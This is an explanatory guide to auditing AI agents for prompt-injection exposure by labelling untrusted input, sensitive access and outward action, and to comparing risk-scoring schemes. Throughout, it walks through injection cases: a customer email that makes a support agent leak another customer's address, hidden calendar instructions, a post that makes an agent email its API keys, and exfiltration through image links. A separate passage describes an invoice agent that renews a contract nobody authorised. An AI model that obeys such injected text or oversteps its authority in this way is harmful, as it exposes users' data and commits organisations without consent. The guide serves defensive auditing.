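An auditor has to establish which of three properties each agent in the inventory has: untrusted input (A), sensitive access (B) and outward action (C). The labels depend on what the agent can reach, not on what its builders meant it to do. An agent that answers questions about deliveries has sensitive access if its search tool can open every customer's record.

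### The procedure

An auditor can classify an agent in four steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, every source of text it reads and every credential it uses. The list should come from the running configuration, because a design document may describe an older version.
2. Label each item A, B or C. One item can have several labels or none. The auditor writes down the reason for each label, and also the reason for leaving one off.
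3. Combine the labels of everything the agent can reach in one session, including its memory and any agents it calls.
4. Trace how an attacker's text could enter through a source labelled A, make the agent open something labelled B, and send it out through something labelled C.

The auditor usually starts the trace by assuming that a path exists, because text from any source in the context window can influence every later tool call. Data the agent has read can also end up in any message it sends or any web address it requests. The auditor therefore looks for something outside the model that breaks the path, such as software that disables the outgoing tools once the agent has opened a customer's record.

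An attacker can use an agent to delete or alter a sensitive record without the agent first reading it or sending anything out, so the auditor has to check for such attacks separately.

### A customer-support agent

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers' emails. It reads inbound email, searches customer records, reads the internal wiki, fetches web pages and sends replies. Some of its labels are obvious, while others depend on details that a list of tools doesn't show:

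| Capability | Obvious labels | Disputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbound email | A: anyone can write to the address. B: the mailbox holds other customers' messages | C, if opening a message marks it as read |
| Search customer records | B | A, because customers fill in some of the fields. C, if the tool can also edit records |
| Read the internal wiki | None | A, if outsiders' text can get into it. B, if it holds anything confidential |
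| Fetch web pages | A | C, because a web address can carry data out. B, if the tool can open the company's internal pages |
| Send replies | C | B, if the company's email account counts as a sensitive system |

However the auditor settles the disputed labels, the agent has all three properties, because reading email gives it untrusted input (A) and sensitive access (B), and sending replies is an outward action (C). The disputed labels matter when the retailer tries to fix the problem. If the retailer requires approval for replies but overlooks the web tool, an attacker can still make the agent send a customer's address in a web request.

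The simplest attack needs only the access described by the obvious labels. An attacker writes in about a return and adds an instruction to look up another customer and include that customer's address in the answer. The agent searches the records and replies with the address. Allowing replies only to the person who wrote in would not help, because that person is the attacker. A redesign has to limit something else, such as which records the agent can open.

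### Who can write to a source

Classifying a source by who can change its content is better than classifying it by whether it is internal. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) counts part of a web page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays.

Seip and colleagues classify content as user-generated if a user can influence it, even if someone else wrote it. The time on a forum post counts because the person posting chose when to post. The word "created" in front of it does not, because the site prints the same word for everyone. The test also includes some items that could hardly carry an instruction, such as the number of open issues in a software project. They accept this because people can agree more easily on who can change a piece of text than on whether it could carry an attack.

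An auditor can apply the same test to a company's own sources by asking whether anyone outside the trusted group can change what the agent reads. This catches several sources that look internal:

- a wiki that suppliers can edit, or into which employees paste customers' emails;
- a customer record with a delivery note that the customer typed;
- a shared folder that receives files from outside;
- a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

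A blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes an attack in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had a calendar tool and another tool that could run code on the user's computer. A calendar therefore needs label A as well as B, though an auditor might assign only B because it holds private appointments.

A source's content isn't trustworthy just because the user told the agent to consult it. In one test by Seip and colleagues, the user tells the agent to ask a colleague how to set up some software, and the colleague's chat messages contain the attack. In other tests, the attacker writes from an address that closely resembles a real colleague's.

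#### Pages that mix trusted and untrusted text

An agent that operates a browser sees trusted and untrusted content side by side, such as a shop's menu next to its customers' reviews. Labelling the whole page A is safe, but it prevents the agent from relying even on the site's own buttons. Seip and colleagues built a system called SA-CUA that labels each part of the screen separately:

1. SA-CUA starts with all the page's content hidden from the model that chooses the agent's actions.
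2. It takes the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's structure that software provides for screen readers, and removes the text.
3. A language model proposes rules for which regions the site's operator controls, such as the navigation bar. Because this model sees no page text, an attacker cannot use the page to persuade it.
4. A final check compares each rule with the actual text. It can delete rules but cannot add any.
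5. When the agent runs, ordinary software reveals only the regions that the remaining rules cover, plus a few exceptions such as prices and dates.

They tested the labelling on 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications. People had labelled the 20,744 visible items by hand, 8,515 of them as untrusted. Of the untrusted items, 2,048 could show only something limited, such as a price or a date, and the other 6,467 could contain free text. An earlier method, untrusted content masking (UCM), works the other way round: it shows everything except the regions a language model has marked as untrusted. UCM works only on web pages, so this comparison covers the 115 web screens:

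| Method | Model that proposed the rules | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| UCM | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| UCM | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

SA-CUA also left no untrusted free text visible on the desktop applications. This result may not hold elsewhere, because the thousands of items came from only 160 screens, and items on the same screen tend to be similar. Seip and colleagues also designed both the method and the definition used for the hand labels.

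Hiding so much reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On 36 ordinary desktop tasks with no attack, the unprotected agents completed 58.3%, while agents using SA-CUA completed 30.6% or 38.9%, depending on the model. The hidden buttons and menus don't account for the whole drop, because some of those tasks required the agent to act on untrusted information that it had no way to verify.

The comparison supports treating a source as untrusted by default until someone can show that no outsider can influence it. A missing A label can let an exposed agent pass the audit, which is worse than the extra review or inconvenience an unnecessary label causes. SA-CUA covers only A. Seip and colleagues warn that an agent using it could still disclose confidential information, for example in a public forum post, so B and C need their own labels.

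### How far the agent's access extends

An agent often has more access than its task requires, especially when it inherits an employee's credentials. The auditor should label everything the agent's credentials and tools together allow it to do.

A tool's name and description are weak evidence of its access, so the auditor needs to see what inputs it accepts and which account it uses. Suppose the support agent's database credential also allows refunds. If the agent's search tool accepts only a customer number and returns that customer's record, the agent cannot issue a refund. If the tool accepts any database command, the agent can do whatever the credential allows, and the search tool should be classified as C as well as B.

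MCP servers that run on an employee's computer need the same check. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in MCP's documentation that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". A server for reading project notes may therefore be able to open the employee's other files, unless its code or the operating system prevents it.

Access to files can also give an agent access to other systems. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) describes an attack that begins when a user asks an agent for recent posts about a conference. One post contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to run a "routine diagnostic". The agent opens its MCP settings file, which contains API keys for other services, and emails the contents to the attacker. If a file tool can open such a file, the tool's B label covers everything those keys give access to.

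Some tools need all three labels. One of the tools Zhao and colleagues examined, execute-command, runs any command on the user's computer. An agent can use it to download a web page, open a private file and upload that file to another server. An agent with unrestricted use of such a tool has A, B and C even if it has no other tools.

### Ways out and changes of state

An auditor can find outward actions by asking who could observe the result of each agent action. A tool that fetches any web address is an outward channel, since the website's owner sees each request. A search tool is usually a weaker channel, since the query goes to the search company and an attacker would rarely see it. A tool that can open only a fixed list of addresses may not be an outward channel, provided no attacker can see the requests those sites receive.

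Image links are easy to miss because the agent doesn't need a tool to use them. Suppose support staff review the agent's drafts in a web application that loads images automatically. An injected instruction can make the model include an image whose address contains a customer's details. When an employee opens the draft, the browser requests the image and sends those details to the server in the address, before the employee has decided whether to send the reply. The auditor therefore has to list every place that displays the agent's output and check whether it loads images or link previews.

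Data can also leave through shared documents and issue trackers. In their attack tests, Zhao and colleagues sent data out by writing to a Notion page, creating a document in Feishu and opening an issue in Linear, a project-tracking service. Such a tool exposes data outside the organisation only if outsiders can read the page, document or issue, so the auditor needs to know the sharing settings.

Closing a ticket or editing the wiki changes something without sending data anywhere, so it counts as C only under Meta's rule. An auditor who records "sends data out" and "changes state" as separate kinds of C can apply either rule to the same table. The distinction also helps in choosing a fix, because blocking outgoing messages doesn't protect the records the agent can edit.

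### Memory, other agents and sessions

A session under Meta's rule may not match what other software calls a session. In July, a revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions. A server that has to link a call to earlier ones now gives the agent an identifier, which the agent passes back as an ordinary input. To find where a session ends under Meta's rule, an auditor has to check when the agent's own software starts a new context window.

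Memory can carry an attacker's instruction into a later session, so the auditor should combine the labels of all sessions that share the same memory, unless the memory is reliably checked between sessions. For the support agent, this applies to any notes it saves after one conversation and reads before the next.

Other stores can work like memory even if nobody calls them that. The agent may summarize a customer's email in a ticket that another agent reads the next day. An edit to the wiki is a change of state for the agent that makes it and untrusted input for every agent that later reads the page. The auditor can find these links by comparing where each agent writes with where other agents read.

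If one agent can call another, the auditor should combine their labels into one set, including the A of a sub-agent that only returns summaries of web pages. Developers sometimes restrict the sub-agent to a short answer of a fixed kind, such as a date or an email address. This leaves an attacker no room for a long instruction, but the attacker may still choose the answer. Seip and colleagues argue that even a yes or no can steer the main agent the wrong way, and a false email address could lead it to send a confidential report to an attacker. A restricted answer reduces the risk from A, but the auditor should keep the label unless something checks the answer against a trusted source.

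### Labelling thousands of tools

Labelling by hand is slow if an organisation uses hundreds of tools. Zhao and colleagues labelled 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers with the help of a language model. They used three classes that follow the stages of a data theft:

- external ingestion tools fetch text from sources an attacker could control (A);
- privacy access tools read local files or a user's private data (B);
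- network access tools send or publish text to outside destinations (C).

These classes are closer to Willison's trifecta than to Meta's rule. For example, a tool that only deletes records fits none of them, but Meta would label it C.

The language model read the name, description and accepted inputs of each tool and of the server's other tools, then proposed labels with reasons. Three reviewers checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that might be useful to an attacker. The team ran these tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and planted fake secrets where possible to see whether a tool could read them or send them on. The tests confirmed 1,062 of the tools, or 8.7% of all those examined.

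Most of the model's mistakes were unnecessary labels. It found 98.0% of the labels the reviewers accepted, and 85.5% of the labels it proposed were correct. The reviewers read the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They took an average of 21 seconds to check each tool. At that speed, an organisation could check 300 tools in less than two hours. Its auditors might take longer because they also have to check credentials and sharing settings that a public description doesn't contain.

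The 4,604 tools that the tests did not confirm may still be dangerous. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily get, for instance because registration required a credit card. Other servers depended on complicated software or did not run reliably. An auditor shouldn't remove a label just because a test could not run.

| Class | Tools | Servers with only this class | All servers with this class |
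|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion (A) | 487 | 121 | 128 |
| Privacy access (B) | 406 | 149 | 155 |
| Network access (C) | 190 | 89 | 96 |

Of the 1,360 servers, 370 (27%) had at least one confirmed tool. The figures 121, 149 and 89 appear to leave out servers with tools in more than one class. Zhao and colleagues describe them as the numbers of servers with at least one tool in each class, but they also report the larger totals in the last column. Their separate categories add up to 368 servers rather than 370, which suggests a small counting error.

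#### Why counts per server are too low

Only two of the servers had all three classes, so an audit that examined one server at a time would pass almost all of them. But an agent can connect to several servers that together have all three. The servers don't need to share a supplier or communicate with each other, because the model reads one server's output and generates the input to the next.

Based on the published counts, a server drawn at random from the sample has roughly a 1 in 680 chance of offering all three classes, and ten such servers have about a 1 in 5 chance of offering all three between them. The real chance could well be higher because users don't choose servers at random, and someone who wants a useful office assistant is likely to connect email, files and web access.

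Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such combinations work in practice. They chose popular tools from each class and built ten chains, nine of them from tools on different servers. With automatic execution turned on, they asked Cursor to fetch a page or message containing a malicious instruction, ten times for each chain. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email through Gmail, worked eight times. The chain that always failed combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers think the model was less likely to use these tools together because they had little to do with each other.

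The results also depended on the model. In a separate test of the web page, file and email chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A more resistant model makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't change the agent's labels, which describe what the agent could do if the model followed an attacker's instruction.

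### The growing use of tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies by function 177,436 tools published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Over those 16 months, action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65%.

Usage here means downloads, because Stein could not see whether an agent ever called a tool. Download records existed for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Stein warns that the figures may mainly show which tools developers are trying out. They also leave out companies' private tools and the ready-made connections in products such as ChatGPT. Only 36% of published tools were action tools when each tool was counted once, regardless of popularity.

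An auditor would label a different share of tools C than the 65%, because Stein classes internet search as perception and memory as reasoning, even though a web request can send data out and a saved note can carry an attack into another session. A language model made the classifications, and 14 human experts who each checked 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time.

Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. In Stein's data, 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. An agent with an unrestricted browser has both untrusted input (A) and outward action (C), so under the Rule of Two it cannot also have sensitive access (B) without supervision. If the browser is logged in to the user's accounts, it provides B as well.

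### Whether MCP's own labels can be relied on

MCP lets the supplier of a server attach descriptions, called annotations, to each tool. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about how the tool behaves:

| Hint | Meaning | Value if the supplier leaves it out | Relevant label |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | No | C, for changes of state |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | Yes | C, for how serious a change could be |
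| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No | None |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | A, and sometimes C |

None of the hints covers sensitive access, so even a complete and accurate set cannot show whether an agent has all three properties. A correct hint can also mislead. For example, a tool that fetches web pages may be read-only because it modifies nothing, but its requests can still carry data out. "Outside" could also mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond the company's network.

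The bigger problem is that suppliers write the hints for their own tools. As the Model Context Protocol post explains, a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore requires client software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Many suppliers provide no hints. The default values then assume the worst, but not all software follows them strictly.

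An auditor can draft the labels using hints from the organisation's own servers, then check them against the code and credentials. A hint from an outside supplier can justify adding a label, since a supplier has little reason to exaggerate a tool's risks, but it shouldn't be the only reason to remove one.

In March 2026, developers had five proposals open for new annotations or related features, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity that could help identify A and B. The Model Context Protocol group working on annotations says it is an open question whether more are worth standardising. It is also considering annotations for individual tool responses. These could distinguish a wiki page that an employee wrote from one that contains a customer's email, which a single label for the whole wiki tool cannot do.

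## What criteria and evidence decide whether an agent passes?

An agent fails the Rule of Two if untrusted input (A), sensitive access (B) and outward action (C) can meet in one unsupervised session. The labels show which properties the agent has, but the auditor also needs evidence of whether a reliable control keeps them apart or makes the agent wait for approval. Several groups have published scoring schemes as an alternative, but an agent that breaks the rule can still score well.

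### The pass/fail test

The test is about what an agent could do, so an agent with no past incidents can still fail. For example, a support agent fails if one email could make it reveal a customer's address, even if it has answered 10,000 emails without an incident.

Supervision has to cover every way of completing the attack. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that approval before sending comes too late to stop an agent from reading sensitive records, and that the data may leave by a route that needs no approval.

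Missing evidence counts against the agent for all three properties. For example, if nobody can tell what a credential gives access to, the auditor should record sensitive access as present. Otherwise, teams with poor records would pass more easily.

### What counts as evidence

| What the auditor checks | Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input (A) | Can anyone outside the trusted group put text in the context window? | Write permissions and sharing settings for every source; a filter outside the model that drops text by other authors | The owner's assurance that a source is internal; an instruction to ignore commands in documents; a detector's catch rate |
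| Sensitive access (B) | What can the agent's tools and credentials open or control? | Permissions in the system that holds the data; a refused request for a record outside them | An instruction to open only certain records; a tool's name; logs in which the agent never opened anything else |
| Outward action (C) | What can the agent send or change? | Each tool's permissions; network rules; a refused request to an outside address | An instruction not to send data; the absence of a tool called "send"; a supplier's read-only hint |
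| Session | Can text from one task reach the next? | The code that starts a new context window; the contents of any memory and who can write to it | A closed chat window; a new ticket number |
| Supervision | Can the action finish if nobody approves it? | A test call without approval that the receiving system refuses; settings that stop users and the agent from disabling the gate | A policy that staff must approve actions; an approval screen with an "always allow" button |

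Several entries in the last column are standing instructions that the developer gives the model in the system prompt. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and recommend applying the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, before anything enters the context window. An agent shouldn't be able to open a record that the person it acts for can't open in the company's ordinary application.

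The retailer could prompt its support agent to look up only the customer who wrote in, but an attacker's email might persuade the model to look up someone else. The retailer could instead have the search tool take the customer number from a login the customer has completed, and ignore any number the model supplies. An auditor can confirm that restriction by reading the tool's code, and it holds even if the model obeys the attacker.

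Rittenhouse and Johnson's most important recommendation is to deny tool calls by default. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks each call and refuses it unless a rule allows it. The rules are good evidence for B and C because the auditor can read exactly which calls the agent may make. The auditor still has to confirm that every tool call goes through the engine.

#### Testing the control instead of the model

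An auditor can send the agent test injections and fail it if any of them work. If none work, that doesn't prove the agent should pass, because an attacker may find better wording. A more useful test is to assume the model has already obeyed the attacker, make the forbidden tool call directly with the agent's own credentials, and see whether the receiving system rejects it.

OpenAI also wants validation to show that each control works at the boundary, close to the system it protects. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Even if the agent proposes the change, the repository's own rules should stop it from reaching production. The auditor looks for the refusal in the repository's log because the model generates the agent's account of what it did.

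Tools also need testing in combination, because blocking an agent's email tool achieves little if its command line can send out the same data.

#### Records of what happened

OpenAI recommends recording at least the following for each important action: who started the task, which agent acted, which tool it called, where the data went, any approvals or refusals, and the result. An investigator can use these records to tell a blocked attempt from a completed one.

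Many agents don't keep such records. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) assessed 13 open-source agents using a new format for listing what an agent may access, change and remember. It also scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, based on logging, log retention and similar features. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, while agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.0. The scores are based on the agents' documented designs, and a company deploying an agent could add its own logging.

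When another company runs the agent's platform, the auditor can check the access the customer has granted but has to ask the provider how it separates customers and protects their credentials. A detailed description is better evidence than a bare assurance, but neither shows that these controls work.

### Adversa AI's risk quadrant

A pass or fail doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ, 2026) combines damage, exposure and defences in one number. Adversa is a security vendor, and it developed AIRQ with contributors from other companies and industry bodies. The formula is:

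AIRQ score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

These letters don't mean the same as in the Rule of Two. Here A is attack surface, B is blast radius and D is defence:

| Axis | What Adversa scores | How the points combine |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface (A), how easily an attacker can compromise the agent | Ten factors, including outside data, memory and tool execution, with 0 to 4 points each for exposure and up to 2 more for published attacks, to a maximum of 5 | Weighted average, scaled to 1–10 |
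| Blast radius (B), how much damage a compromised agent can cause | Six factors: code execution, files, network, credentials, autonomous action and deployment, with 0 to 4 points each | Weighted average, scaled to 1–10 |
| Defence (D), how well controls reduce the risk | Five factors: input filters, isolation, action controls, output filters and monitoring, with 0 to 3 points each | Sum, from 0 to 15 |

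A higher AIRQ score is better. Adversa AI labels scores of 6 or more "minimal risk", 5 to 6 "low", 4 to 5 "medium", 3 to 4 "high" and anything below 3 "critical".

#### Published attacks and the trifecta floor

Adversa adds points to an attack surface factor when someone has published evidence of an attack on that product. A theoretical attack adds 0.5, and a demonstration in a research setting adds 1. A moderate vulnerability in the public register adds 1.5. A severe vulnerability, a real incident or an attack that requires no action from the user adds 2. Products that nobody has studied get no extra points, so a low attack surface score may partly reflect a lack of research.

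Adversa gives any agent with the lethal trifecta an attack surface score of at least 4.8. This floor applies even if the agent has strong controls, because Adversa counts those under defence. The trifecta's conditions follow Willison's version of the rule rather than Meta's.

An attack surface score at the floor of 4.8 doesn't guarantee a warning. Adversa also sorts agents into four quadrants, divided at an attack surface of 5 and a defence of 7, so an agent at the floor lands on the less exposed side. With a defence below 7, it is a "Humble Provider", which Adversa describes as having the "lowest risk posture by construction". With a defence of 7 or more, it is a "Tight Operator", which Adversa calls safe but limited in its usefulness. Adversa requires a written review of agents this close to a line, but the review can't change the score. An auditor using Willison's rule would fail the agent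 in either quadrant.

#### Evidence tiers and approval controls

Adversa limits the points for each defence according to the evidence for it:

- Up to 3 points if outsiders can verify the control, for instance from published tests or open-source code.
- Up to 2 points if the vendor has documented how it works in technical detail.
- Up to 1 point if an assessor can only infer it from the product's architecture.
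- No points without evidence.

This prevents a vendor from earning full marks with marketing claims. But Adversa's method is inconsistent about closed-source products. The tiers allow 2 points for a well-documented control, while other passages allow only 1 if outsiders can't verify it. For a product with five such controls, the defence score would be 10 or 5. If the product scored 6 for attack surface and 5 for blast radius, its overall score would be 6.17 ("minimal risk") or 4.22 ("medium risk"). Anyone using the method has to choose one reading and apply it to every product.

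The limit on approval controls is stricter. If a user can bypass approvals in one step, such as with a command-line option or an "always allow" button, the agent gets at most 1 point for action controls. The same limit applies if users can permanently exempt kinds of commands from approval, because the exemptions accumulate until few commands need it. An auditor can apply the same rule to the pass/fail test by not counting an approval gate as supervision if the user can switch it off, unless an administrator has locked it on.

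#### Default settings

Adversa scores products in their documented default configuration. Optional sandboxes and enterprise controls appear in a product's profile but don't raise its score. This suits a buyer comparing products, but an auditor needs to assess the agent as the company runs it, because the company may have turned on a sandbox or connected ten more MCP servers.

Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (2026) recommends scoring each agent both as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it, and reports that the two scores often differ by several points. For the published scores, a series of AI systems collects and assesses public evidence, then people review flagged results and approve the final set. Adversa states that the quadrant (AIRQ) is neither a penetration test nor a certification.

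### Working through the AIRQ formula

Suppose an agent gets 3 points on every attack surface factor, and nobody has published an attack on it. Its attack surface is 3/5 × 10 = 6. It gets 2 of 4 points on every blast radius factor, which makes its blast radius 5. It has 4 points for defence. The score is:

5 × (6 × 4/7 + 5) / (6 + 5) = 5 × 8.43/11 = 3.83

The company could improve the agent's defences or give it more power. The last two rows show the extremes of the scales:

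| Agent | Attack surface (A) | Blast radius (B) | Defence (D) | AIRQ score | Adversa's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3.83 | High risk |
| Same agent with better defences | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5.78 | Low risk |
| Original agent with more power | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.13 | Minimal risk |
| Most exposed and powerful, no defences | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | High risk |
| Least exposed and powerful, full defences | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.19 | Critical risk |

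Giving the original agent more power improves its score more than doubling its defences does. On Adversa's separate scales, the more powerful agent's attack surface and defences both fall in the high-risk band and its blast radius is critical, yet its overall label is "minimal risk". A nearly harmless agent with full defences gets the worst label.

#### Why the score rises with the damage

The formula multiplies the blast radius by a fraction, which is a weighted average of D/7 and 1. The weight on D/7 is the attack surface, and the weight on 1 is always 5. If defence (D) is 7, the fraction is 1 and the score equals the blast radius. Weaker defences lower the fraction, and they lower it more for a more exposed agent. For a given attack surface and defence, an agent that can do more damage always scores higher.

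Adversa intends this, and describes the score as a measure of "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when its defences match the exposure. The score treats blast radius as a proxy for capability because an agent that can run code and change systems can do more useful work as well as more harm. Adversa wants the score to reward well-defended capability and penalise both undefended capability and unnecessary limits on what an agent can do.

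The formula only partly does this. With a defence below 7, a larger attack surface lowers the score, but a larger blast radius still raises it. If a company cut the powerful agent's blast radius from 8 to 5, as an auditor would normally recommend, the score would fall from 6.13 to 3.83.

When defence is above 7, even an increase in exposure raises the score. Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack on tool execution in the better-defended version of the agent. Adversa would add a point to that factor, which has a weight of 15%, raising the attack surface from 6 to 6.3 and the score from 5.78 to 5.80. The trifecta floor can have the same effect. With a blast radius of 5 and a defence of 9, raising the attack surface from 3 to the floor of 4.8 increases the score from 5.54 to 5.70.

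The cut-offs are also matters of judgement. Adversa describes a defence score of 7 out of 15 as the point where more controls are present than absent, although 7 is slightly less than half. It acknowledges that the factor weights reflect editorial judgement and that two people may score the same agent differently.

For an audit, the AIRQ score is better understood as capability adjusted for exposure and defence than as a measure of risk. Adversa calls the labels a reading aid and tells users to consider the evidence for each factor. An auditor should read the three axes separately, starting with blast radius and defence, because a blast radius of 8 with a defence of 4 needs attention whatever the overall score.

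### OWASP's vulnerability score

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, scores vulnerabilities instead of whole agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with CVSS 4.0, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T] × M

- F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, with 0, 0.5 or 1 point each.
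- T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical.
- M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

A higher AIVSS score means more risk. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift a long-running assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the assistant's factors add up to 6.5. With T at 0.97 and no mitigation, the result is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08, which OWASP rounds to 7.1 and rates "high". Since most of the score comes from the agent's capabilities, OWASP advises restricting its autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw.

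With strong mitigation (M = 0.67), the same flaw would score 4.7, or "medium". No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated "high" or "critical", however much damage it could cause. OWASP therefore assumes weak or no mitigation unless the assessor can show that the controls work under realistic conditions. It calls the 0.67 figure provisional.

AIVSS avoids AIRQ's problem with damage, because a flaw with more serious consequences gets a higher CVSS score and so a higher risk score. But it has no rule for the trifecta, and none of its ten factors covers whether strangers can write to something the agent reads. An organisation could therefore score every known flaw without noticing that an agent breaks the design rule.

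OWASP warns against averaging the scores of different flaws or treating small differences as meaningful. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both "critical" and should get equal priority. Scores from different versions of the scoring system aren't comparable either. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of the add-on skills that agents load, notes that version 0.8 combines its factors differently from version 0.5.

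### How much depends on the formula

Dutta and Moharir tested how much a score depends on the formula. Their main formula uses an agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, its memory, and governance weaknesses. They then scored the same 13 agents with a second formula that subtracts penalties and uses different weights.

The two formulas ranked the 13 agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But when they sorted the agents into five risk levels, they agreed on only six of them. The same people wrote both formulas, so schemes from different organisations might agree even less.

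The main formula also hid some dangerous combinations. Seven of the agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, but only one of them scored "high" overall and none scored "critical". Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not to certify them.

### Using a verdict and a score together

| | Pass/fail test | AIRQ | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor assesses | An agent as the company runs it | An agent product, by default as the vendor ships it | One vulnerability in an agent |
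| Effect of greater possible damage | None, once the agent has sensitive access | Better score | Worse score |
| Effect of the lethal trifecta | The agent fails, unless Meta's exceptions apply | Attack surface of at least 4.8 | No separate rule |
| A control without proof | Doesn't count | 0 to 2 points of 3, depending on the documentation | At most a 17% reduction in the score |

The pass/fail test doesn't rank the agents that fail. An agent that could leak the staff lunch list fails in the same way as one that could leak every customer's bank details. If most agents fail, a list of failures gives little idea of where to start. In Adversa's sample, 98 of 100 products had the trifecta and would therefore fail.

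An agent that passes the test can also cause serious damage. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to expire and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to another contract. No attacker is involved, so this could happen even if the agent reads only trusted text and passes.

An auditor can deal with both problems by recording the verdict and then assessing the possible damage separately. A useful concept for that assessment is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For the support agent, that might be emailing one customer's address to a stranger or, if the search tool returns records in bulk, emailing the whole customer list.

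The auditor can rank failing agents by this effect and use the AIRQ axes as a checklist for estimating it. A score shouldn't turn a fail into a pass, because good marks for monitoring or isolation can offset a missing approval gate in the total without stopping the attack.

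## When is an agent redesigned, and when is an approval gate enough?

When an agent fails the audit, its organisation can redesign it so that it no longer combines untrusted input (A), sensitive access (B) and outward action (C). It can also put an approval gate in front of the dangerous actions, accept the risk or shut the agent down. A redesign protects more reliably because nobody has to notice the attack, but it usually removes something that made the agent useful. A gate lets the agent keep its abilities but takes up a reviewer's time. It works only if every dangerous action passes through it and the reviewer can recognise a bad request.

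### The choices for an agent that fails

| Remedy | What the organisation does | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a property | Takes away the tool, data or source of text behind A, B or C | Every task that needed it | Another tool provides the same property |
| Narrow a channel | Limits the agent to fixed recipients, sources or records | Requests outside the limits, which go to staff | An attacker misuses a permitted recipient or site |
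| Split the agent in two | Gives one agent the strangers' text and the other the sensitive access, and lets only restricted values pass between them | Details that don't fit the restricted values | Free text passes between the agents and carries the attack |
| Switch one way between modes | Has software turn off outward actions before the agent opens private data | Any return to the web in the same session | Memory carries an attack into a later session |
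| Add an approval gate | Makes chosen actions wait for a person or another reliable check | Staff time and speed | The reviewer approves an attack, or an action avoids the gate |
| Accept the risk | Names an owner and an expiry date | Protection, since the agent still fails | Nobody reviews the decision when it expires |
| Retire the agent | Shuts it down and revokes its credentials | The agent's whole benefit | Employees replace it with a shadow agent |

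An organisation should generally consider the remedies in this order. Removing a tool that nobody uses has no downside, and the limit holds whatever the attacker writes. Narrowing, splitting and switching also enforce the limit in software, but they take more work and are easier to get wrong.

Narrow channels need particular care because a permitted destination can look safer than it is. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant that may write to colleagues without confirmation. This would keep data inside the company, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore a security alert. Data can also leak through permitted websites. Anthropic's incidents with its own agents included data leaving through approved domains, according to ZenML's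 *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of an account Anthropic published in May 2026.

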